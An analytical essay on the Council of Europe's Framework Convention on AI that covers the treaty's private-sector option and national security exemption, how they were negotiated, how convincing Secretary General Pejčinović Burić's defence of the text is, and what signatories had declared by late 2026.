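# Marija Pejčinović Burić's defence of how the AI Convention treats companies and national security

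## What does the Convention say about companies and national security, and how was this agreed?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), drawn up by the Council of Europe, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join it promise to keep the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the three values in its full title. Critics have focused on how it treats companies and national security. Each state chooses how far the treaty's detailed duties apply to private companies, and AI activities that protect national security are largely exempt from those duties, as is anything to do with national defence. Marija Pejčinović Burić, who was Secretary General of the Council of Europe when governments adopted the text in May 2024, defended it as strong and balanced.

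The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU members as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. A court in Strasbourg enforces the Council's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which binds every member. Countries outside Europe can join many of the Council's treaties, including the AI Convention. A state, or the EU, becomes a Party to the AI Convention only when it formally accepts the obligations, normally by ratifying; signing alone is not enough.

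The Secretary General leads the organisation and speaks for it, but has no vote on its treaties. Pejčinović Burić, a former foreign minister of Croatia, held the office from September 2019 to September 2024, when Alain Berset, a former president of Switzerland, succeeded her. Officials in her Secretariat prepared early drafts of the Convention with Thomas Schneider, chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), where government delegations negotiated the text. The organisation's 46 member states could vote in the CAI, and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part as observers. The Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, then gave an opinion on the text but could not amend it on its own authority. Finally, the Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers, had to adopt it.

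### Article 3, paragraph by paragraph

The Convention covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 3, reprinted in full in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). A Party's obligations depend on who is acting and for what purpose.

Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party "shall apply" the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The Explanatory Report, a non-binding guide that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, extends this to every level of government and to companies working under a public contract. So a software firm that scores benefit claims for a welfare office comes under the same rules as the office.

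Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors, including most of the companies that build and sell AI. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from their activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must file a declaration with the Secretary General stating whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". This choice is the private-sector option. A Party may amend its declaration at any time, and nothing in Article 3 stops it from moving to the looser alternative. However, it may not use the option to reduce its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

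The choice matters a good deal because Chapters II to VI hold nearly all of the treaty's substance. They contain the principles (dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy, reliability), remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, notice to people that they are dealing with a machine, and a duty to identify and reduce risks.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a human rights lawyer at Lund University, uses the general law of state responsibility to explain how "shall apply" and "shall address" differ in law. She writes that a ministry's conduct counts as the state's own, and so does the work of a contractor exercising the ministry's powers. If the welfare office's system leaves claimants with no information and no way to complain, the state itself may have breached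 the specific articles on remedies. When a bank uses AI to turn down loan applications, its conduct is not the state's, and the treaty places no duties on the bank. The state's only duty is to respond suitably to the risk. Unless the state has declared that Chapters II to VI apply to companies, anyone alleging a breach has to argue that this response fell short of the Convention's general purpose, which is much harder than pointing to a missing complaints procedure.

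The duty to "address" the risks still has some content, because according to the Explanatory Report a Party must adopt or maintain measures against them, not merely acknowledge them. Article 24 requires the Party to report on those measures within two years of joining to the Conference of the Parties, where the Parties review how they are carrying out the treaty. But under the Explanatory Report, the measures can be administrative or voluntary instead of new legislation. Stoyanova compares the outcome with states' existing duties under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from harm by private actors, and she finds the two ways of meeting Article 3(1)(b) hard to tell apart. Part of the difficulty is that most articles in Chapters II to VI also require a Party only to "adopt or maintain measures", which according to the Explanatory Report can again be non-binding. A Party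 that chooses to apply these chapters in full to companies must therefore act on a fixed list of subjects, but it keeps much of its freedom over what to do.

Under Article 3(2), the national security exemption, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The paragraph adds an "understanding" that such activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes. How far that understanding is binding is disputed. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a company as well as an intelligence service. The Convention still applies to ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and to dual-use systems (those with both security and civilian applications)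 in so far as their intended use is civilian.

Article 3(3) also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(4), the defence exclusion, is the shortest paragraph and the most absolute: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It includes no understanding about international law. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit, and noted in the Explanatory Report that international law still covers military AI.

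### How governments reached the compromise

There is little official public record of the negotiations. A closed drafting group dealt with the contested points, and when Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that these, including the states' positions, were not public. Outsiders know the positions from leaks, press reports and the interviews used in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). This study, by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, gives the fullest account.

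Early drafts covered companies outright. The "zero draft" of June 2022 applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", but it already left out national defence. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called the scope unclear and too broad. It also doubted whether anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage, and asked how "national defence" related to the wider term "national security". Statewatch, the civil liberties group that leaked the document, pointed out in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the UK, unlike several other delegations, had not asked for the treaty to cover the private sector.

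The United States wanted a treaty about government use of AI and little else. Hoxtell traces this to domestic law, since Congress was still debating its approach to AI, the president's executive powers reached federal agencies much more readily than companies, and American negotiators did not want to get ahead of policy at home. At Washington's request, the drafting moved behind closed doors in early 2023. By that June the US had a formula, which the news site Euractiv published in *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). The Convention would bind states only on AI used by them or for them, and any Party could declare that it applied more widely. Negotiators called this the opt-in. Euractiv reported that the UK, Canada and Israel supported the push to limit the treaty to public bodies, and that the CAI's secretariat had so far gone along with the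 opt-in idea for the sake of wide participation. An anonymous source told the site that the Council of Europe also hoped for American money for outreach. A single unnamed source is weak evidence for that claim, though the wish for American participation is well documented elsewhere.

The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, instead wanted an opt-out model, under which the treaty would apply to companies unless a Party exempted itself. This matched the EU's AI Act, then nearing completion, which regulates both public and private actors.

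In July 2023 a new working draft dropped the direct coverage of companies, but the question remained open. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December offered three versions:

- Option A applied the Convention to all AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and drew no line between public and private.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and entities acting for them. For private entities, each Party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
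- Option C started out as broad as A. Separate clauses then called for "all appropriate measures, including legislation" on the public side, but only for steps "to address progressively risks and impacts" where private entities were concerned.

The final Article 3(1) follows the structure of Option B and uses the verb from Option C, without the word "progressively". None of the three options contains the compulsory declaration.

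The same draft contained four alternatives on national security. The narrowest let a Party restrict provisions of the Convention where activities were necessary to protect essential security interests. Another preserved whatever measures a Party "determines are necessary", consistent with its obligations under international law. The other two released a Party from applying the Convention to the protection of "essential" security interests "if" its activities complied with international law, and one of them also required respect for democratic institutions and processes. This last version is the closest to what governments agreed in March 2024, but they loosened it. They removed "essential", changed AI used "to protect" security to activities "related to the protection of" security, and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that".

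Hoxtell's interviews suggest that the EU, rather than the US, was responsible for the national security exemption. American officials argued that the treaty should cover national security, partly because governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not then join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had exempted only military uses, but member states insisted on exempting national security as well, citing the EU treaty article that reserves the subject to them. They also gave the Commission no mandate to bring it into the Convention. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, in early 2024 the Commission resisted an automatic exemption for companies but supported leaving out AI developed exclusively for national security and defence. The US eventually gave way on national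 security. Civil society groups, which had opposed the exemption, could claim some credit for the language on international law and democratic institutions.

The dispute over companies stalled the talks at the CAI's plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. According to the law-firm commentary *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* in the National Law Review, the Commission had offered a time-limited opt-out. The Americans held to their opt-in. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the US and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The US had no vote as an observer, but a global AI treaty would have had little reach without the country that is home to the leading AI companies. Many EU members felt this, and Germany, France, Spain, Ireland and several others preferred a weaker text with more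 signatures. They also had little to lose at home, because the AI Act would bind companies there whatever the Convention said.

CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that Canada, Japan and the UK backed the United States on companies into the final week. Of the three, only the UK is a member of the Council of Europe and had a vote, although some law-firm accounts list it as an observer. Their reasons are less well documented than the American ones. In comments from 2022, the UK raised concerns about burdens on companies, and Japan about breadth and feasibility. Canada consulted its public on the treaty but had still not signed it in December 2024, as Meyer (2024) noted in *The first international treaty on AI governance*. Canada and Japan both signed in 2025.

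The CAI approved the text at its plenary of 11 to 14 March 2024 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) that the drafting group had settled the scope too late for the full committee to debate it seriously. An open letter from civil society groups against both carve-outs had not changed the outcome. The United States avoided any obligation to apply the treaty's detailed rules to American companies, while the Commission got the declaration, which requires each Party to put its choice on record.

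Hoxtell counts this as a victory for the opt-in, while the political scientist Mahmoud Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, describes the "other measures" route as an opt-out. Neither label quite fits. Every Party has to address the risks companies create, so companies are not outside the treaty by default. But the detailed obligations apply to them only if a Party says so. Governments had fought over this point, and the outcome on it is much nearer to the American proposal than to the European one.

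In its April opinion, the Parliamentary Assembly asked for changes to the security and defence clauses. On 17 May 2024 the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention with both clauses unchanged from the CAI's draft. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, about two weeks before Pejčinović Burić left office. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the UK, the US and the EU were the first to sign.

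## What did Pejčinović Burić say in defence of the text?

Pejčinović Burić promoted the Convention from September 2023, when governments were still negotiating it, until the signing ceremony in September 2024. She defended it in general terms, praising it for covering AI systems from start to finish, for the range of people who had helped to shape it and for being open to countries outside Europe. She also promised further instruments to go with it. No known statement of hers deals with the private-sector option or the national security exemption.

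### From New York to Vilnius

In September 2023, at a side event of the UN General Assembly, Pejčinović Burić described a treaty on the design, development and use of AI, built on existing human rights and rule-of-law standards. She named Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, the United States and Israel as taking part alongside the 46 member states and the EU, and invited others that "share our aims and values" to join them. She did not say whose use of AI the treaty would cover, although the American proposal to limit it to public bodies had been in the press since June. That November, she used almost the same words when an interviewer asked how AI could be compatible with human rights and democracy (European Movement Switzerland, *Interview of Marija Pejčinović Burić, Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, 2024).

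On 5 February 2024 she spoke at Brdo in Slovenia, ten days after the CAI's January plenary had ended without agreement on companies. Her speech, *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did not mention the deadlock. Her list of outside countries now also included Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. She said their contributions, and those of around 70 non-governmental organisations and private-sector interests, would help make the final text "a strong and balanced one".

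The CAI finished its draft on 14 March. In a statement the next day, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024), Pejčinović Burić called this "an extraordinary achievement" and said she was convinced that the treaty would "bring everyone together in appreciation of its impact". The treaty had already drawn some criticism, and the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported her words in an article headlined *European Data Protection Supervisor disappointed with Council of Europe’s Framework Convention on AI*.

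When the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May, Pejčinović Burić presented it as a response to the need for a legal standard that states on different continents could support. Véronique Leblanc highlighted this point in her Agence Europe report, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. The Council of Europe's press release that day explained both the private-sector option and the national security exemption in the organisation's own words, not in its quotation from her.

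She gave her fullest defence on 19 June in Vilnius, in the keynote *EuroDIG 2024* at an annual European forum on internet governance. She covered the treaty's principles, how it was produced and the work still to come. The first ten signatories signed the Convention on 5 September, also in Vilnius. The Council of Europe's announcement quotes her calling it "a strong and balanced text" and hoping that ratifications would follow quickly.

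### Does the text cover both sectors?

Pejčinović Burić made the claim most relevant to the dispute over companies in her EuroDIG keynote. She said that the Convention obliges governments to provide accessible safeguards and remedies. These would help to stop AI systems from "going off the rails", she said, "both in the private and the public sectors", and would ensure justice if they did.

How far that is true of the private sector depends on what each Party chooses. The articles on safeguards and remedies are in Chapters II to VI, so they cover a bank's customers only where the Party has declared that it will apply those chapters to private actors. No state had made that choice in June 2024, because the treaty opened for signature eleven weeks after the speech. Her description of the text was therefore partly a forecast of what governments would do with it.

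Pejčinović Burić could safely have said that every Party must address the risks companies create, but she promised more than that by referring to "safeguards and remedies".

Her claim about the public sector also has an exception, because the national security exemption can put the work of intelligence services beyond the treaty's safeguards and remedies. Other human rights law may still bind these services, but she was describing what this treaty adds.

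Covering the whole lifecycle does not fill these gaps. In her March statement, Pejčinović Burić said that the legal framework covers AI systems "throughout their lifecycles, from start to end". This specifies the stages at which the rules apply, from design to retirement, but not whose systems they apply to. A treaty could cover every government system at every stage and still exclude all commercial ones. The coverage is also not quite "from start to end", because Article 3(3) makes an exception for research and development.

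At EuroDIG she added that the principles are technology-neutral, so that gaps opened by rapid technical advances "are closed - and remain closed". This approach is sensible, since principles that name no particular technique are less likely to go out of date. But the gaps at issue in Article 3 come from governments' choices and have little to do with the speed of technology. If a Party amended its declaration and moved to the looser alternative, the treaty's protection against companies could shrink without any change in the technology.

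### Does a broad drafting process make a balanced text?

Second, she argued in March that the text "strikes the right regulatory balance precisely because" governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed to it. At EuroDIG she listed the contributors as 46 member states, 11 other states, the EU and 68 non-state actors, including academics, private businesses and civil society organisations. She said this "big-tent" approach "has delivered".

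She never defined "balance" in these texts. Her remarks at EuroDIG suggest that she meant a balance between innovation and regulation, though she also said there that it would be wrong to see the two as weighing against each other, and that they should move in tandem. On this reading, the Convention is balanced because it lets AI flourish while protecting people's rights. She did not address whether governments also struck a fair balance between binding companies and attracting more signatures.

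The word "precisely" makes the argument stronger than the evidence allows. A broad process can produce a narrow treaty, and the same states and organisations would have taken part whichever of the three scope clauses in the December 2023 draft had been chosen. Their number therefore can't show that the final version was balanced. When Pejčinović Burić predicted a "strong and balanced" text at Brdo, the clause on companies was still unsettled, and in September she used the same words for the result. It is hard to see what outcome would have led her to withdraw them. The phrase expressed confidence in the process, and readers can learn little about Article 3 from it.

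The number of participants also does not show how much influence each had. The 68 non-state actors were observers, so they could advise but not vote. The total does not show how many were companies and how many were human rights groups, what each asked for, or whether governments listened. The process was also narrower than her description suggests on the disputed clauses, which a closed drafting group settled. Civil society groups had opposed both carve-outs, so their presence in the talks does not mean they agreed with the outcome.

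Having so many delegations and specialists read the drafts made technical mistakes less likely to survive, and governments that had spent two years on the text knew what they were being asked to sign. Pejčinović Burić made the second point at EuroDIG, where she said that many of the countries she hoped would join were "already well-versed in the content". The first ten signatories had all taken part in the negotiations, as had Canada and Japan, which signed in 2025. Broad participation seems more useful for explaining why states were willing to sign than for answering the text's critics.

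### Does openness to the world bring rules closer together?

At Brdo she described the convention as "Made in Europe, but open to the world". The risks of AI do not stop at Europe's borders, so rules that only European states accept will leave much of the problem unaddressed. The Council of Europe already had experience with treaties that countries outside Europe can ratify. At EuroDIG she cited two of them, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which she called the "gold standard" in its field, and Convention 108, which has protected personal data for more than four decades. She said the AI Convention had the potential to help "converge AI regulation" among countries that share the organisation's values.

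This is correct as a statement about who may join, and the early signatures gave it some support. Israel and the United States signed on the first day. The Council of Europe's announcement *Canada and Japan sign Council of Europe’s first ever global treaty on AI* counted eleven earlier signatories. But signatures alone did not bind anyone to the treaty's rules.

Convergence is the weaker part of the claim. Suppose two countries ratify the treaty. One applies Chapters II to VI to its banks, while the other relies on administrative guidance and voluntary codes, which the Explanatory Report allows. Both can be complying with the treaty, yet a customer refused a loan may be much better protected in one than in the other. The two governments would share a vocabulary and aims, and they would have to report to the same Conference of the Parties. This may well bring their laws closer over time, but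 the treaty does not require them to treat companies alike.

The openness she praised supports a serious argument for the private-sector option, which she did not mention. Strict rules on companies might have kept out the United States and several of its allies, and a looser treaty with many members could protect more people than a stricter one with few. Her hope at EuroDIG that "as many citizens as possible gain from what it has to offer" fits this argument, but reading it as a defence of the option is an inference. She did not say that governments had accepted weaker duties for companies in return for wider membership, so she never had to argue that the exchange was worth it.

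### Will later instruments fill the gaps?

Pejčinović Burić conceded a limit only at this point, saying at EuroDIG that a treaty that cuts across all sectors "alone is not enough" and that the Council of Europe would add binding and non-binding instruments for particular fields. On bias, for example, it would work on how to prevent AI systems from entrenching discrimination and how AI might promote equality. The CAI would also prepare tools by the end of 2025 to evaluate how the Convention was being carried out.

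She could point to existing sectoral work. At Brdo she had described guidelines on the use of information technology in elections, which member states had adopted two years earlier, and an ethical charter on AI in courts, whose five principles include non-discrimination and keeping users in control of their choices. She also mentioned work on AI in prisons and probation, on facial recognition and on health care. So the promise of sectoral instruments was credible, and some of them could apply to companies, such as those that sell systems to hospitals.

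But she conceded only that general principles need more specific rules to go with them, which is true of most framework treaties. She did not suggest that the framework itself left anything out. Non-binding guidance cannot impose a legal duty that a Party has chosen not to accept. A new binding instrument could, but governments would first have to agree on it, and they had just struggled to agree on how to treat companies. Evaluation tools may reveal that a Party's "other measures" amount to very little, but would not by themselves oblige it to do more. She did not propose any instrument for national security, and defence is outside the organisation's remit.

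### What she left out

Her silence on the two clauses is easier to understand in the speeches of September 2023 and February 2024, when governments were still negotiating them. As head of the Secretariat, she may have wanted to avoid taking sides, though this too is an inference. It does not explain the later texts, because the clauses were settled by 15 March. The EuroDIG audience worked on internet governance, and she raised the private sector with them herself, but she did not mention that each Party would decide how the rules applied to companies. Her closest reference to security was a hope for "safer, more secure Artificial Intelligence", which concerned the technology rather than intelligence services.

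She also took questions in the Parliamentary Assembly on 16 April 2024, the same week as its urgent debate on the draft Convention. *Rapport d'information*, the French senator Alain Milon's (2024) record of the session for the French Senate, says she mentioned AI as a field in which the organisation was preparing new instruments, and members asked about her five years in office, the Middle East and the teaching of history. The Assembly's own summary, *Secretary General's question time at the Parliamentary Assembly*, also reports no exchange about the treaty's scope. On 24 June she addressed the Assembly for the last time as Secretary General. The summary of that session, *Secretary General highlights Council of Europe's 75th anniversary at Assembly Summer plenary session*, says only that she mentioned the Convention when reviewing her term.

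It would be too strong to say that she never answered the critics of Article 3, because a member may have asked about companies or security in an exchange that the summaries left out. *Discours 2024*, the organisation's list of her speeches, also records an address at the signing ceremony on 5 September, separate from the few sentences in the press release. Paulius Perminas's *Setting up Russia tribunal requires ‘bulletproof’ legal base* (2024) reports her remarks to journalists in Vilnius that day, which concerned the planned tribunal for Russian aggression against Ukraine.

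Her position as Secretary General may partly explain this reticence. She spoke for an organisation whose member governments had just approved the text, and she wanted them to ratify it, so dwelling on the clauses that had divided them would have been awkward. But the freedom to choose was a selling point for any government worried about burdens on its companies, and she left others to make that argument.

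## Does the private-sector option leave a loophole?

The private-sector option does leave a loophole, though a smaller one than the Convention's first critics feared. Every Party must address the risks companies create, but a Party that takes "other appropriate measures" need not guarantee the people affected any specific protection. Pejčinović Burić's claim about safeguards in both sectors depends on Parties choosing to apply the Convention's obligations to companies. By late 2026, Norway and the EU had chosen to do so, Ukraine had chosen other measures, and the treaty was not yet in force.

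### What the critics objected to

The broadest protest came on 5 March 2024, six days before the last round of talks, in the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). The center was one of over 90 civil society organisations behind the letter, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* (2024). The signatories included the European Broadcasting Union, a federation of soldiers' associations, digital rights groups such as Access Now, and several dozen academics and other individuals. They wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, and wrote that letting states leave companies out would give those companies "a blank check".

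The signatories were criticising the December 2023 draft, and the final text is better than the outcome they described because no Party may leave companies out altogether. But they demanded equal coverage and did not get it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Although he sat in the EU's delegation, the EDPS (2024) publicly warned on 11 March, as the last round of negotiations opened, that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". He argued that limiting the treaty to public bodies would contradict the Committee of Ministers' order for a binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across all sectors. He also expected the draft's general provisions to lead governments to apply the treaty differently, which would undermine legal certainty.

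The final text partly addresses the first point because it covers companies, but it makes the second problem worse. Governments could already interpret the same vague article differently, and the private-sector option also lets them take on different obligations.

The phrase "significant loophole" comes from Opinion 303, which the Parliamentary Assembly adopted on 18 April 2024 on the basis of Ævarsdóttir's report. The Assembly had already asked in 2020 for a treaty that covered private actors, and it now complained that letting each Party decide by declaration was "far from ideal for legal certainty". It also saw a conflict with existing law, since the Strasbourg court already requires states to protect people against human rights abuses by private actors. The Assembly called on all member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies in full when they ratified, and to report on how they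 had done this.

The Assembly did not, however, propose changing the clause, although the same opinion contains eleven other amendments. Ævarsdóttir explained in her report that governments had struggled so hard to reach the compromise that reopening it was unrealistic. The Assembly could therefore only ask its members not to use the loophole it had identified. Ævarsdóttir had preferred full coverage, but would have accepted an opt-out under strict conditions, with the treaty applying to companies unless a Party said otherwise. She described the system governments agreed instead as "à la carte".

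ENNHRI, the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, observed the negotiations and made the most precise version of the criticism. In a statement that Ævarsdóttir reproduces, it said that treating the private sector differently, "including non-binding regulation", created "an important protection gap". The problem is less that there are two routes than how little the second requires a government to do.

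Stoyanova's later comparison of the drafts shows that the obligations shrank while governments were arguing over whom they should cover. The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 gave an "AI subject", meaning a person affected by an AI system, the right to see the relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft removed most of these rights, along with direct coverage of companies. The final text requires states to have measures on similar subjects, but it no longer grants individuals those rights. Even a Party that applies the whole convention to its companies is therefore committing to less than the early drafts would have required.

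Hoxtell expects "exemptions of most private sector activities" to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemptions" is too strong, but his account of companies' behaviour during the talks supports his concern. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others took part, but their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. American companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them, and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. The drop may partly reflect agreement with the general approach, since business representatives told Hoxtell they saw value in a binding treaty. Still, companies that feared new burdens would probably have kept attending.

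### What the treaty's defenders can answer

Hoxtell quotes Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, as arguing that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible" and leave governments room to fit their obligations into domestic law. This fairly describes Article 3(1)(b), which lets governments choose only how they meet their obligations, but it does not answer ENNHRI's objection. If voluntary measures can be enough, it is hard to say how little a government could do without breaking the treaty.

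The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states, yet it requires them to protect people from harm by private parties. So although defenders can also point out that the AI Convention places duties only on states, whichever route they take, this doesn't explain why the state's own duty should be lighter when a company runs the system.

The European Convention on Human Rights narrows the gap considerably within Europe, because all 46 member states remain answerable to the Strasbourg court whatever they declare under the AI Convention. Stoyanova also reads Article 3(1)(b) of the AI Convention as itself creating a duty to regulate private actors, which includes preventing harm. Canada, Japan and the United States have human rights obligations too, but no one can take them to the Strasbourg court, so the option leaves the widest gap in the countries it was designed to attract.

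The reporting requirement is the most substantial answer to this concern. Ævarsdóttir called it "a compensation" for the unequal treatment of the two sectors. After its first report, each Party must report periodically to the Conference of the Parties, which can identify problems, recommend how Parties should interpret the treaty and help to settle disputes. According to the draft explanatory report, Parties should take these recommendations into account in good faith, although they are not binding. The drafters also wrote that they expected Parties choosing other measures to develop their approach over time. The Assembly hoped that peer pressure would encourage these Parties, including those outside Europe, to do so.

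There is some precedent for relying on the Conference. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for stronger rules on companies, conceded that the text fell short of expectations but put his hopes in the Conference. He credited the equivalent committees for the data protection and cybercrime conventions with making those treaties global benchmarks. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the AI Convention. The data protection treaty, Convention 108, applies to both public and private bodies, so its committee could build on duties that every Party had accepted. The Conference may instead have to judge whether a voluntary code conforms with the AI Convention's "object and purpose", which is a much vaguer test.

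The Conference's powers are also limited. No rule fixes how often it must meet, and Ævarsdóttir failed to get an explicit power to monitor Parties into the text. She argued that the Conference could derive one from its power to identify problems and make recommendations, and the Assembly urged it to conduct "a proper review". Its member governments will decide whether it does, and some of them may themselves have chosen the looser option.

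### One job applicant in two countries

Suppose a supermarket chain uses its own AI system to rank job applicants. It rejects a woman who suspects that the system marks people down for employment gaps, which would particularly disadvantage mothers. The chain is not acting for any public authority, so what the treaty requires depends on the private-sector option. As Stoyanova notes, the Explanatory Report lists recruitment among the areas where one side holds much more power than the other.

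In the first country, the government has declared that it applies Chapters II to VI to companies. It must then have measures on discrimination, transparency and accountability in private recruitment, and on assessing the risks of systems like this one. If the system has violated her human rights, she must have an accessible and effective remedy. She should be able to get information about the system, and she must have an authority to complain to.

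She would rely on the national law that implements this, not directly on the Convention. The treaty treats equality and privacy as "principles" instead of individual rights, which Ævarsdóttir regretted, and it ties remedies to the domestic legal system. It does not guarantee that a person will look at her application again. But if the country has no complaints route, she or a campaign group can point to the article the government has failed to implement.

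In the second country, the government has chosen other appropriate measures. It has published a voluntary code for employers, which the supermarket chain has not signed. She may still win under ordinary discrimination or data protection law, but she could use those laws even if her country had not joined the AI Convention. If they don't require the chain to explain how the system works, she cannot point to an article of the treaty that does. She would have to argue that the government's measures as a whole are too weak to serve the treaty's purpose. A government that had issued a code, trained its labour inspectors and promised a review would have a reasonable defence.

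Both countries must designate a body to oversee compliance with the Convention, because Article 26 lies outside the chapters covered by the option. In the first country, that body can check private recruitment against a list of subjects, while in the second it can only check whether the government has addressed the risks in a suitable way. If the woman had applied to a ministry, both countries would have the same obligations to her.

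A declaration is only a rough guide to how well she would be protected in practice. A country with strict employment law that chose other measures could protect her better than one that applied every chapter through weak measures. But the first country would not have to maintain a minimum level of protection. If it later repealed its employment law, she would have much less basis under the Convention for holding the government to account.

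### What governments had done by late 2026

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Convention and one ratification, by the EU. The signatories were the EU, fifteen Council of Europe member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The most recent were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, which signed between December 2025 and June 2026.

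The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count towards those three. Its 27 countries will not supply them either, because under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026) only the Union itself is to become a Party. The three must come from the other nineteen members, and more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, none of them had ratified it. Until the Convention enters into force, no government has to report under it and there is no Conference of the Parties to apply pressure.

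Only three signatories had filed a declaration on companies. The others did not have to yet, since a government may wait until it ratifies.

When it signed the convention in September 2024, Norway declared that it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. The one-sentence declaration has no conditions.

Ukraine signed in May 2025 and chose "other appropriate measures", although the Assembly had asked every member state a year earlier to do the opposite. Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no measures, so a Ukrainian job applicant cannot tell from it what to expect. Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act if it joined, so its companies may well face detailed rules eventually. It is also free to amend the declaration. But its choice shows that the looser route appeals to governments in Europe as well as to the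 non-European states that negotiators had in mind.

The EU took longest to decide, and its choice covers the most people. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) set out the plan to join the Council of Europe treaty. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to give its consent on 11 March 2026. The member states' governments approved the plan in April, and the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

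The EU has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, through the AI Act and possibly other EU law. This gives the Assembly what it had asked for in more than half of the Council of Europe's member states. But it should change little for companies, because the Council of the European Union decided that the EU would carry out the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU legislation. The declaration also seems to leave out companies that develop AI systems in the EU and sell them only abroad.

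An applicant to a supermarket in Lyon would therefore depend on how well EU law protects her. The AI Act lists recruitment among its sensitive areas, but Stoyanova points out that a system in such an area can still avoid the "high-risk" category and its duties. The system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics should remain high-risk, while one that only sorts CVs by date might not. The Convention could become more useful to her if the EU ever weakened the Act, since the EU would still have promised other countries to apply Chapters II to VI to companies.

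The EU could also have a large say in how strictly the Conference treats other Parties. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes there, one for each member state. If the EU does not get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join the Convention alongside it. Because so few other Parties are expected, a bloc of that size might be able to press for a strict reading of "other appropriate measures", if its governments wanted one.

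The United States signed on the first day but has neither ratified nor filed a declaration. Its negotiators had accepted duties for government contractors because these matched the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Hoxtell notes that the Trump administration later rescinded that order. So the United States, whose objections did most to shape the clause, has no obligations under it for its companies or its own agencies. Canada, Japan and the UK, which backed the American position, have also signed but have neither ratified nor filed declarations. Until one of these four files a declaration, it will remain unclear what "other appropriate measures" would mean in a country with a large AI industry.

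## Do the security and defence exemptions leave people unprotected?

When a government relies on the national security exemption or the defence exclusion, people keep their existing human rights but lose the checks that the AI Convention would have required before and during the use of an AI system. The Strasbourg court makes up for part of that loss in Europe, but people elsewhere have much less recourse.

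### Limiting a right and leaving out an activity

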